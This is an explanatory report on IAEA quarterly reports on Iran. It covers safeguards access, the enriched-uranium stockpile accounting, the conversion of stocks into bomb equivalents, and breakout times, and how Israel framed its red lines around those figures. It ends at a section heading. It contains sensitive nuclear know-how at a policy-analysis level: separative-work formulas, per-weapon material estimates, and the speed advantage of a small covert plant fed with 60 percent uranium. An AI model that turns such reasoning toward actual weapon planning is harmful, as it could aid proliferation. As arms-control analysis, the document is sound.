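# IAEA reports as the public yardstick for Israeli red lines on Iran

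## What is the IAEA, and what was it entitled to see in Iran?

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody turned it to military use. It is based in Vienna and has some 180 member states. For more than two decades its hardest case has been Iran, where inspectors measured how much uranium the country had enriched, and to what level. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That share is 0.7 percent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 percent in the fuel of most power stations and about 90 percent in weapons-grade material. The same centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade material. Other governments therefore closely watch the level and quantity of Iran's enriched uranium.

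The agency's Director General issued a report with the latest figures every three months. Between 2012 and 2025 Israel repeatedly threatened to use force to stop Iran from getting a bomb, and it stated those threats largely in the quantities that the reports contained. Anyone with a copy could judge, at least roughly, how close Iran had come to Israel's red line. The figures depended on what inspectors could see, and Iran widened and narrowed their access several times.

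Israel belongs to the IAEA, whose reports on Iran go to all member states, but it has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection. Because Israel is not a party, inspectors have no general right of access to its nuclear material, and no quarterly report gives the quantity.

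### Who measures and who judges

IAEA inspectors visit the plants, take samples and check the records. They work for the Director General, who signs the reports. The Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi has held that post since 2019. The Director General answers to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 governments. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the yearly conference of all members elects the other 22. Each government on the Board has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides everything except the budget.

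The Statute places the Director General under the Board's control but forbids him and his staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency. In practice, the staff report what they measured and what they could not, for example that they cannot verify the stockpile. Governments, which have interests of their own, then vote on how to judge those findings, including whether Iran is in "non-compliance", meaning in breach of its inspection agreement.

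Inspectors who find a breach are supposed to report it to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to put things right and reports the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that this process is close to automatic on paper, because the Statute uses the word "shall" at each step. In Iran's case, the Board found non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until fifteen months later. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States describe how the Board held back at each meeting in between to give Iran more time.

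The IAEA board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thought concrete action by the Council unlikely, since Russia and China can veto it. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance and suspend a member's privileges. The IAEA Statute does not set a level of enrichment or a quantity of uranium at which a state may use force; Israel set those thresholds itself and took only the measurements from the agency.

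### Four layers of access

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), and its safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974. This basic agreement stays in force as long as Iran remains in the treaty. Under its terms, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), Iran accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, solely to verify that none goes into explosives.

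The method is essentially bookkeeping. Iran keeps an account of every batch of material at every plant and reports each change within thirty days of the end of the month in which it happened. Inspectors check these accounts against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the plants between visits. On a routine inspection they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the records. They give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle uranium enriched above 5 percent and a week's notice at most others, though they may make some visits unannounced. To go anywhere else they need a "special inspection", and Iran must agree to the access. If it refuses, the dispute goes to the Board or to arbitration.

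The safeguards agreement covers uranium, but not mines and ore or the workshops that build centrifuges. It also sets no limit on enrichment, a point that Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* makes about the NPT as a whole. The agency may, however, carry out more inspection as enrichment rises. The agreement sets the amount by the "effective kilogram", which is weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment level, so a kilogram at 60 percent counts for 144 times as much as a kilogram at 5 percent. Iran's production of 60 percent uranium was alarming, but it did not in itself break the safeguards agreement. The Security Council had separately ordered Iran to stop enriching altogether, in resolutions adopted from 2006 to 2010. It lifted that order in January 2016, and the order returned in September 2025.

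Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to give the IAEA the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The safeguards agreement leaves this deadline to a technical annex, which originally set it at 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. Since a plant takes years to build, a government could nearly finish one before it had to tell the inspectors about it. Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old deadline, applied the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped on 23 February 2021.

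The agency has always held that Iran cannot drop the rule on its own. By the time of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that was not applying it. In an earlier dispute, the agency asked for the design of a reactor at Darkhovin in December 2007, and Iran sent it only in September 2009, the month the world learned of a hidden enrichment plant near Qom. The agency called Iran's delay "inconsistent with its obligations", as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*.

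The Additional Protocol deals with places that a state has not declared. States negotiated the model text in the 1990s, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A state that applies the protocol must declare far more about its nuclear industry and give inspectors "complementary access" at short notice to sites outside the list of declared plants. Iran signed its protocol on 18 December 2003 but has never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006, and again from 16 January 2016 to 23 February 2021.

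Even then access was not automatic. According to the IAEA's chronology, Grossi told the Board in June 2020 that Iran had kept inspectors out of two locations for more than four months. The Board passed a resolution, and Iran let the inspectors in later that year.

Iran and the agency disagree about what the safeguards agreement requires without the protocol. In a note published by the Iranian state news agency, IRNA (2014), Iran objected to turning "a voluntary instrument" into a duty without its consent. The agency holds that the safeguards agreement already obliges it to check that Iran's declarations are both correct and complete. Iran is right that no state has to sign a protocol, but the agency's duty to look for undeclared material comes from the safeguards agreement. Without the protocol, the agency has few means of carrying out that duty, so every stockpile figure in its quarterly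 reports covers only material the inspectors knew about.

The last layer came with the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, limited the number and type of centrifuges and banned enrichment at Fordow, the plant near Qom. It also opened much that the safeguards agreement leaves out. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued that May, lists what Iran later withdrew. Inspectors had been able to:

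- enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily on request;
- keep continuous watch on centrifuges in storage;
- count the rotor tubes and bellows from which Iran assembles new centrifuges;
- follow uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, to the plant that converts it;
- monitor the production and stocks of heavy water, which some reactors use.

Together with the Additional Protocol this work cost the agency about €10.4 million a year.

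The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out the rest, including the protocol. In June 2022 it had the deal's cameras and other instruments removed. Inspectors then relied on the 1974 agreement, which covers enriched uranium, and kept regular access to the declared enrichment plants until June 2025. They could therefore still measure the quantities Israel had used to state its threats, though somewhat less precisely, after they had lost the ability to monitor much else.

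### From a confidential text to the newspapers

While the JCPOA's reporting rules lasted, the Director General usually issued two reports on Iran each quarter. One covered enrichment and the stockpile, and the other covered the safeguards agreement and the agency's unanswered questions about undeclared sites. Each was marked "For official use only". Under the safeguards agreement, the agency may give specific information to the Board, but it may publish summaries only if the Board so decides and the states concerned agree.

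The text of the agency's reports usually leaked within hours. On Friday 13 November 2026 the agency circulated its latest report to member states. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, quoted it on the Associated Press wire by 11:22 a.m. Vienna time. Reuters, which had also seen the document, published *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) the same day. That Sunday, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman publicly accused the agency of one-sided reporting, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The Board did not debate the report until the following week.

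Governments officially release the reports at the Board meeting, where they lift the restriction on them. They released the 31 May 2025 report on 11 June, the 3 September 2025 report on 11 September, and the 4 June 2026 report on 10 June. Readers could therefore check a news agency's quotations against the original within two weeks.

This routine made the reports usable as a public measure. They appeared on a known schedule, shortly before the Board met in March, June, September and November. They kept the same categories and units and gave the change since the previous quarter. On 17 May 2025, for example, the total for enriched uranium was 9,247.6 kg, up 953.2 kg. The IAEA staff who wrote the reports worked for neither Israel nor Iran. Because somebody always leaked the text, no government could withhold an awkward number or be the only one to quote it.

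Three months is a long gap between reports on a programme that moves quickly, and the Director General issued extra notices when something changed. The agency's chronology lists seven between the June and September reports of 2022. Iran has never accepted the leaks. In November 2026, after Washington offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the agency to insist on confidentiality, Liechtenstein reported.

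The IAEA also issues these reports only because governments ask for them. When the mandate from the 2015 deal expired in autumn 2025, the Board had to pass a new resolution requesting quarterly reports on the size, location and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium stockpile, but by then inspectors could no longer provide that information.

### Timeline, 2002 to November 2026

Most of these dates come from the agency's reports and chronology, and the earliest from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*.

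| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group reveals nuclear sites near Natanz and Arak |
| 12 September 2003 | The Board calls on Iran to suspend enrichment |
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Iran provisionally applies the Additional Protocol |
| 2006 to 2010 | The Security Council adopts six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme |
| September 2009 | The enrichment plant at Fordow becomes public knowledge |
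| 27 September 2012 | Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, draws a red line at the UN General Assembly |
| 20 January 2014 | An interim nuclear deal takes effect |
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and six powers agree on the JCPOA |
| 16 January 2016 | The JCPOA takes effect; Iran applies the Additional Protocol again |
| 8 May 2018 | The United States leaves the JCPOA |
| 8 May 2019 | Iran begins to abandon its JCPOA commitments |
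| 23 February 2021 | Iran ends JCPOA monitoring, the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 |
| April 2021 | Iran starts enriching to 60 percent |
| June 2022 | Iran removes the JCPOA cameras and instruments |
| 31 May 2025 | The Director General issues the last quarterly reports before the war |
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance; Iran announces a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
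| 13 to 24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran, the United States joins on 22 June, and inspections stop |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| September 2025 | The earlier Security Council resolutions come back into force |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board renews the reporting mandate; Iran cancels the Cairo agreement |
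| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again |
| 10 June 2026 | The Board tells Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council |
| 13 November 2026 | The latest quarterly report; inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power station in the quarter |

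## How does a quarterly report arrive at a stockpile, and how does that become a number of bombs?

The agency's quarterly reports gave the weight of Iran's uranium at four levels of enrichment (up to 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent), but not the number of bombs it could make. Journalists, think tanks and governments calculated that number from the weights, using an engineering formula for enrichment plants and assumptions about how a bomb-maker would behave. The formula explains why a few hundred kilograms at 60 percent alarmed people more than several tonnes at 5 percent.

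### Why 5 percent is most of the way to 90

Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing uranium-238, the heavier isotope that makes up nearly all of natural uranium. *Bibi's Bomb*, a 2012 guest post on Arms Control Wonk, relays an illustration that starts with 1,000 atoms, seven of them uranium-235. Removing 860 uranium-238 atoms leaves 140, so the seven now make up 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves 35, which brings the share to 20 percent. Removing 27 more leaves eight, and seven in eight is close to weapons grade. At 60 percent, about 12 atoms remain, so a plant has only four more to remove to reach that level.

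Counting atoms flatters the early steps a little, because it takes more effort to pull an unwanted atom out of a nearly pure batch than out of a dilute one. Engineers therefore count separative work, in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, which the industry calls tails, and that f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Then:

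SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope, so the formula measures how much sorting the plant has done. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out, so the amount of feed is F = P × (p − w) / (f − w).

Take one kilogram at 90 percent, made from natural uranium (0.711 percent) with waste at 0.4 percent. It needs 288.1 kg of feed and leaves 287.1 kg of waste. The work comes to 1.76 + 1,571.40 − 1,402.74 = 170.42 SWU. In the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, Simon Henderson reached the same figure with a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen weapon test. The same sum for richer starting material gives these results:

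| Starting material | Feed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 288.1 kg | 170.4 SWU | none |
| 5 percent | 19.5 kg | 51.3 SWU | 70 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 17.5 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4.4 SWU | 97 percent |

These numbers depend somewhat on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. A plant run to save uranium strips the waste down to 0.2 or 0.25 percent, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* explains, while a plant run for speed pushes the gas through faster and leaves more uranium-235 behind. With 60 percent feed, leaving the waste at 20 percent cuts the work from 4.4 to 2.2 SWU per kilogram but takes a sixth more feed. The Princeton physicist Rob Goldston calculated in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*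 that Iran had used about 55,330 SWU to make its 60 percent uranium and needed only 564 more to take all of it to 90 percent, so 99 percent of the work was done. His figures fit a plant run for speed, with waste at about 20 percent.

### From cylinders to a total

Iran's centrifuges are linked in chains called cascades, and the enriched uranium hexafluoride (UF6) collects in cylinders at the end of each chain. When plant staff detach a full cylinder, inspectors verify how much it holds. Until then the gas is "in process", and the agency has to estimate the amount.

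For uranium enriched to 60 percent, the IAEA counted only what it had verified when the material was detached from the cascades. For lower enrichment levels, it published Iran's own production estimates and verified the material after it left the cascades. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors could also check the low-enriched uranium still inside the plants. Iran ended that access in February 2021. The IAEA wrote that from then on it could not verify the total "precisely on any given day", because a small part of it rested on Iran's estimates. The agency still calculated a total each quarter for one chosen date.

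This gap barely affected the 60 percent stockpile, the figure that mattered most. By May 2025 inspectors had verified all the 60 percent gas produced at Fordow since November 2022 (432.3 kg) and at the Natanz pilot plant since April 2021 (235.5 kg). They had also verified 19,537.2 kg of 5 percent gas produced at the main Natanz plant since February 2021, though some was always still in the pipes. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) treats the totals as a sound baseline because the gas in process was a small fraction of the stock and inspectors verified it later. Iran could have misstated an estimate only until the gas reached a cylinder.

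Inspectors also checked the enrichment level. In January 2023 they took samples at Fordow that contained particles enriched up to 84 percent, and they later verified that Iran had not accumulated any uranium enriched above 60 percent.

Every total was already out of date when it appeared. The report of 31 May 2025 put the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 408.6 kg as of 17 May. The agency later calculated that the stock had reached 440.9 kg by the eve of the war on 13 June, an increase of 32 kg in less than four weeks.

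### The balance of May 2025

Anyone can redo the May report's sum for 60 percent uranium.

On 8 February 2025 Iran held 274.8 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Over the next fourteen weeks Fordow produced 166.6 kg of UF6 at that enrichment. Of this, 160.1 kg went into product cylinders, and staff recovered 6.5 kg from cold traps that catch gas dumped from the cascades. The Natanz pilot plant produced another 19.2 kg. Uranium makes up about 67.5 percent of the weight of this UF6 and fluorine the rest, so the two plants' 185.8 kg of gas contained 185.8 × 0.675 = 125.4 kg of uranium.

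The last entry in the balance is 8.3 kg of uranium enriched to about 5 percent, which staff at Fordow had mixed with dumped material of much higher enrichment. The resulting cylinder held uranium enriched to somewhere between 20 and 60 percent, and the agency moved all 8.3 kg into the 60 percent column.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Stock on 8 February 2025 | 274.8 |
| Produced at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant | 125.4 |
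| Lower-enriched uranium mixed in at Fordow | 8.3 |
| Stock on 17 May 2025 | 408.6 |

The entries add up to 408.5, and rounding accounts for the difference. The mixed cylinder shows that "up to 60 percent" is a ceiling. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) had already noted in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that the February stock included 5.7 kg of dumped uranium enriched to far below 60 percent. The two lots total 14 kg, about 3 percent of the May figure, which is too little to change any conclusion.

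Between February and May 2025, Iran's total stockpile of enriched uranium grew by about 11 percent, while its stock of 60 percent uranium grew by almost half. On 5 December 2024, Iran had begun feeding 20 percent uranium, instead of 5 percent, into the two Fordow cascades that made the 60 percent product. Albright and colleagues calculated that Fordow's monthly output rose nearly sevenfold, and the 20 percent stock fell from 606.8 to 274.5 kg between February and May. The 60 percent stock was less than a twentieth of the total weight, so the total gave little indication of its growth. Using the slightly larger 60 percent stock of mid-June, Goldston found that it held about half of all the separative work in Iran's possession.

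### Where "nine bombs" comes from

Kilograms are converted to bombs using the IAEA's "significant quantity", which the agency's glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). For highly enriched uranium, meaning 20 percent or more, the value is 25 kg of uranium-235, which allows for losses in conversion and manufacture. At 60 percent enrichment, 42 kg of uranium contains 42 × 0.6 = 25.2 kg of uranium-235, or about one significant quantity.

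Then 408.6 divided by 42 is 9.7, or nine bombs' worth with some left over.

The IAEA supplied both the size of the stockpile and the amount needed for a bomb, but its report did not divide one by the other. *Iran has amassed even more near weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog says* (Liechtenstein, 2025), an Associated Press article, credited the agency with the rule that about 42 kg is theoretically enough for one bomb if enriched further. Grossi spoke of "several" bombs. Netanyahu used the figure of nine bombs when he announced the attack, and after the war *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the IAEA had "assessed" it. A number based on a planning rule thus came to sound like an inspectors' finding.

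The significant quantity is a planning rule that the IAEA uses to decide how often to inspect, so that nobody can divert that much material between two visits. Moore objects to describing it as the amount, or the minimum amount, that a bomb needs, though the Washington Institute describes it as roughly the minimum. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium for its own purposes, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore notes that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states that already underfund the agency would have to pay for it. Money is therefore one reason the IAEA's values stay where they are, and this affects any bomb count based on them.

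### How the count changes with the assumptions

Analysts who looked at the same uranium reached different numbers, mainly because they disagreed about how much a bomb needs.

Albright and colleagues allowed 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium for each weapon, containing about 22.5 kg of uranium-235. They calculated that the February 2025 stock of 274.8 kg would yield 174 kg of weapons-grade material, enough for seven weapons. At the same rate, the May stock would yield ten. Iran Watch, a website that tracks the programme, assumed 16 kg of metal in the finished core, the amount in a design that had circulated on the nuclear black market and that Iran had had access to. Because about a fifth of the material is lost in manufacture, it allowed 20 kg of 90 percent uranium for each weapon. It also took "up to 60 percent" to mean 54 percent. This cautious assumption raised the feed needed for each weapon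 from about 30 kg to 33.4 kg, and the count still came to twelve weapons.

Lincy and Milhollin cite some experts who think that 7 kg would be enough for a bomb-builder of medium skill who accepted an explosion slightly smaller than Hiroshima's.

| Assumption about each bomb | 60 percent uranium needed | Bombs from 408.6 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 25 kg of uranium-235, waste at 20 percent | 49 kg | 8 |
| 25 kg of uranium-235, almost none left in the waste | 42 kg | 9 |
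| 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium (Albright and colleagues) | about 39.5 kg | 10 |
| 16 kg metal core (Iran Watch) | 33.4 kg | 12 |
| 7 kg metal core, other assumptions as for 16 kg | about 14.6 kg | almost 28 |

A state could also skip the last enrichment step and build a "gun-type" device, the design used on Hiroshima, directly from 60 percent uranium. The device would not need a test, but it would be large and heavy and would use far more material. Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran had enough for "one or more", but they thought Iran was unlikely to take this route because the last enrichment step takes so little time.

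A weapon count calculated for one stock also may not hold for another. Goldston also got nine weapons, but from the mid-June stock of 440.9 kg and with a good deal of uranium-235 left in the waste. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock grew before Israeli attack, IAEA says* gave ten for that same stock, which is the result of dividing it by 42 kg per weapon. Two days before the war, Lincy and Milhollin wrote that Iran could fuel up to eight warheads from its 60 percent uranium, but their own allowance of 33.6 kg per warhead gives twelve from the May stock and eight from the February stock.

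Confusing the units causes a larger error than any of this. The agency reports the stock in kilograms of uranium but production in kilograms of gas (UF6). The 408.6 kg of uranium in May 2025 was about 605 kg of gas, and anyone who divided 605 by 42 would count fourteen bombs. The February stock weighed 406.5 kg as gas, so anyone who compared that figure with May's 408.6 would conclude that Iran had produced almost nothing in between. Israel's 2012 limit of 240 to 250 kg of 20 percent uranium dates from a period when the agency reported Iran's output as gas.

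The count of nine weapons covers uranium at only one enrichment level. Iran Watch calculated that if Iran had also enriched the rest of its uranium to weapons grade, it would have had enough for 27 weapons in all, including two from the 20 percent stock and thirteen from the 5 percent stock. Most people left these additional weapons out because that enrichment would have taken much longer.

### Breakout time

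Breakout time is the separative work still needed to produce one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, divided by the work a country's centrifuges can do in a day. In a 2021 example, the Washington Institute assumed that Iran had centrifuges with a combined output of 6,000 separative work units (SWU) a year and fed them uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. Each kilogram enriched to 90 percent then takes 17.70 SWU, so a year yields 338 kg, containing 305 kg of uranium-235. That is twelve significant quantities, or one a month.

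Iran's breakout time was usually estimated at two or three months before the 2015 deal and more than a year while the deal held. By the spring of 2025 the estimates were down to days. The US Institute of Peace's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* cited experts who thought ten days possible. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, which went to Congress with information up to 11 May, put the time at "probably less than one week", as quoted in cdrsalamander's *What is the Shelf Life of Intel Reports?*. Albright and colleagues reached the same figure for Fordow alone. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that Natanz and Fordow together could produce about 130 SWU a day, against 96 SWU needed for each bomb, and concluded that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week.

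The time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb fell mainly because it could start from 60 percent uranium instead of natural uranium, which cuts the work for each bomb about 39-fold. The capacity of its centrifuges also grew roughly ninefold. The deal had limited Iran to 5,060 old machines rated at about one SWU a year each, and by February 2025 its working centrifuges could do some 43,800 SWU a year. Goldston calculates that a single cascade of 175 modern machines could turn 60 percent uranium into one bomb's worth every 25 days. The stockpile figure came to matter so much because, with enough uranium at 60 percent, Iran no longer needed a big plant.

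These are minimum times. They assume that no centrifuge fails and that operators lose no time rearranging the cascades, but Iran's programme had a long history of breakdowns and sabotage. Even if a sprint took three times as long, it could begin and end between two quarterly reports, and only inspectors at the plants or spies could have caught it in progress.

### What the stockpile figure leaves out

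Weapons-grade uranium comes out of a centrifuge as a gas. A bomb needs it as machined metal, and the IAEA estimates that the conversion takes one to three weeks. The builder also needs shaped high explosives, a firing circuit and a source of neutrons to start the chain reaction, and has to make them work together. The weight of a uranium stockpile doesn't show whether Iran has done any of this work. It could do much of it while enriching uranium and on a laboratory scale, which makes the work hard to detect.

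Estimates of the time needed for this work, known as weaponisation, varied far more than estimates of breakout. Iran Watch gives a range of a few months to two years for the period before the June 2025 strikes. USIP estimated that Iran would need several months to more than a year to have a warhead fitted to a missile. The Miami Herald reported that US intelligence agencies thought before the war that Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in around three to six months. An official could therefore have truthfully said that spring that Iran was a week or half a year away, depending on whether he meant the uranium or the bomb.

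The figure also doesn't cover undeclared sites, and a large stock of 60 percent uranium made a small hidden plant much more useful. Iran Watch considered a plant with 1,044 centrifuges in a space of about two and a half basketball courts. Such a plant would take more than four years to make fuel for five weapons from natural uranium, but about 45 days from 60 percent uranium.

People who had read the same reports disagreed about whether Iran meant to build a bomb at all. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003 (Tollast, 2025, *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*). That same month Albright and colleagues wrote that Iran's weaponisation work was "steadily making progress", out of the inspectors' sight. In May the Defense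 Intelligence Agency thought Iran's leaders had probably not decided to restart the old programme. On 17 June, with the war under way, Grossi said on CNN that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to move to a weapon (Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

The stock was some evidence that Iran intended to build a bomb. Iran had no reactor that needed 60 percent uranium in such quantities, and the IAEA called the accumulation a "serious concern" because no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level. But a government that wanted only a bargaining chip would also have built up the same 408.6 kg.

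## How did Israel state its thresholds in terms the reports could show?

On 27 September 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu introduced Israel's best-known threshold at the UN General Assembly by drawing a red line across a cartoon of a bomb, just below the words "final stage". The bomb represented the uranium that Iran would need for its first weapon. Netanyahu told the delegates that his account came from public reports that "anybody can read" online, not from secret intelligence. The Board had released one such report, the IAEA's August report on Iran, two weeks earlier.

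### Why he chose uranium and not the weapon

In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) argued that other countries had to stop Iran while it was still enriching uranium. He compared the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon to gunpowder and the detonator to a fuse. Iran needed many years, thousands of centrifuges and very large plants to enrich enough uranium, he said, and other countries could see those plants and bomb them. But it could make the detonator in under a year, perhaps in a few months, in a workshop the size of a classroom, and assemble the device in another small building. He thought nobody was likely to find either place in a country bigger than France, Germany, Italy and Britain combined. For more than two years, he added, the intelligence agencies had not known that Iran was building an enrichment plant under a mountain.

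This argument was about which targets intelligence agencies could find and aircraft could hit. Dore Gold, a former adviser to Netanyahu, added a point about inspectors when he defended the speech in the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Prime Minister Netanyahu's Red Line on Iran*. He wrote that inspectors could enter Natanz and Fordow, but that Iran kept them out of places such as Parchin, where they suspected it had built a chamber for testing explosives.

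The IAEA's August 2012 report supports his point. The agency gave the enrichment plants' output of 20 percent enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but for Parchin it had only satellite images. These showed that since the agency first asked to visit, Iran had demolished five buildings, scraped the ground over a wide area and covered the building that inspectors wanted to see.

The United States drew its line at a nuclear weapon, and no quarterly report could show whether Iran had crossed it. Gold quoted Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, who asked, if Iran went up to the threshold without assembling a weapon, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" Later American statements were no easier to check. Brewer and Miller recall in *A Redline for Iran?* that President Joe Biden promised Iran would never get a nuclear weapon on his watch, and that his envoy Robert Malley warned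 against Iran getting "too close for comfort".

Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu's measurable red line implicitly treats one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as essentially equal to a bomb. By his own estimate, Iran would still have needed weeks or months after reaching that line to finish enriching, and up to a year to build a detonator if it had not already started on one. Reaching the line would have given early warning, but it would not have shown that Iran was building a weapon.

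### From a drawing to 250 kilograms

In his UN speech, Netanyahu divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages and drew his line just before the end of the medium stage, without specifying a weight of enriched uranium. He said that Iran was well into that stage and would finish it by the following spring, or the following summer at the latest, if it kept enriching at the same rate.

Michael Herzog, a retired Israeli brigadier general, complained that nobody could tell whether "90 percent" on the drawing meant most of the way to a bomb or uranium enriched to 90 percent (Herzog (2012), in *Beyond the Red Line*). Gold said the percentages referred to the share of the enrichment work already done.

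Others converted the red line in the drawing to kilograms. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that one bomb required 225 kg of 20 percent enriched uranium, and BICOM, a British group that publishes briefings on Israel, used the same figure soon after the speech. By April 2013 Netanyahu himself was using 250 kg. The Forward's *Israel's Credibility on Line Over Iran Threats* gave the limit as 240 to 250 kg. The difference between 225 and 250 kg mattered little because Iran was making nearly 15 kg a month and could produce the extra 25 kg in less than two months.

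The unit mattered much more. All these figures are weights of uranium hexafluoride gas, the form in which the agency then reported Iran's output. *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Collina and Davenport, 2013) puts the requirement at about 250 kg "in gaseous form", and the running totals that Netanyahu quoted in 2013 match the agency's figures for gas. A stock of 250 kg of gas contains about 169 kg of uranium, of which some 34 kg is uranium-235. That is 9 kg more than a significant quantity, which allows for the uranium-235 lost in the waste during the last enrichment step.

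If Netanyahu had meant 250 kg of uranium, his limit would have equaled about 370 kg of gas. Iran had produced only 324 kg of gas in total by May 2013, so it could not yet have crossed that limit.

### The reports as a scoreboard

Iran made 189.4 kg of 20 percent gas between the start of production in February 2010 and August 2012. It had set aside 96.3 kg for conversion into uranium oxide, a solid it used to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and had diluted another 1.6 kg. That left 91.4 kg as gas, a little over a third of the way to 250 kg.

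Israel's red line was now specific enough for outsiders to forecast when Iran would reach it. BICOM calculated that Iran, with 90 kg in stock and an output of about 15 kg a month, would have the 225 kg needed for a bomb by the spring or summer of 2013. Since the line was at least six months off, it also inferred that Israel would not openly attack Iran's nuclear sites before the end of 2012.

These forecasts assumed that Iran would keep all its new output as gas, but it had not done so in the previous quarter. Collina and Kimball (2012), in *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran*, pointed out that the available stock was essentially the same as in May, although Iran had produced another 43.8 kg since then.

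Each new IAEA report updated the figures for judging how close Iran was to the red line. After the February 2013 report, Netanyahu's office declared that it "proves that Iran is continuing to make rapid progress toward the red line" (Israeli Prime Minister's Office's *PM Netanyahu's Office Responds to the IAEA Report*). Collina and Davenport, of the Arms Control Association in Washington, used the same figures to show that Iran still had less than one bomb's worth of material and remained years from a workable arsenal. Neither side disputed the figures, but they disagreed over whether to fear a stock of fissile material or a usable weapon.

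The table gives the agency's figures for 20 percent uranium as the line came closer, in kilograms of gas and rounded.

| Report | Produced to date | Converted, set aside or diluted | Left as gas | Share of 250 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 98 | 91 | 37 percent |
| November 2012 | 232 | 97 | 135 | 54 percent |
| February 2013 | 280 | 113 | 167 | 67 percent |
| May 2013 | 324 | 142 | 182 | 73 percent |

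The apparent fall from 98 to 97 is due to rounding, so Iran kept all its new output as gas between August and November 2012. It removed about 15 kg from the stock in the next quarter and about 29 kg in the quarter after that, two thirds of that quarter's output.

### The counting dispute of spring 2013

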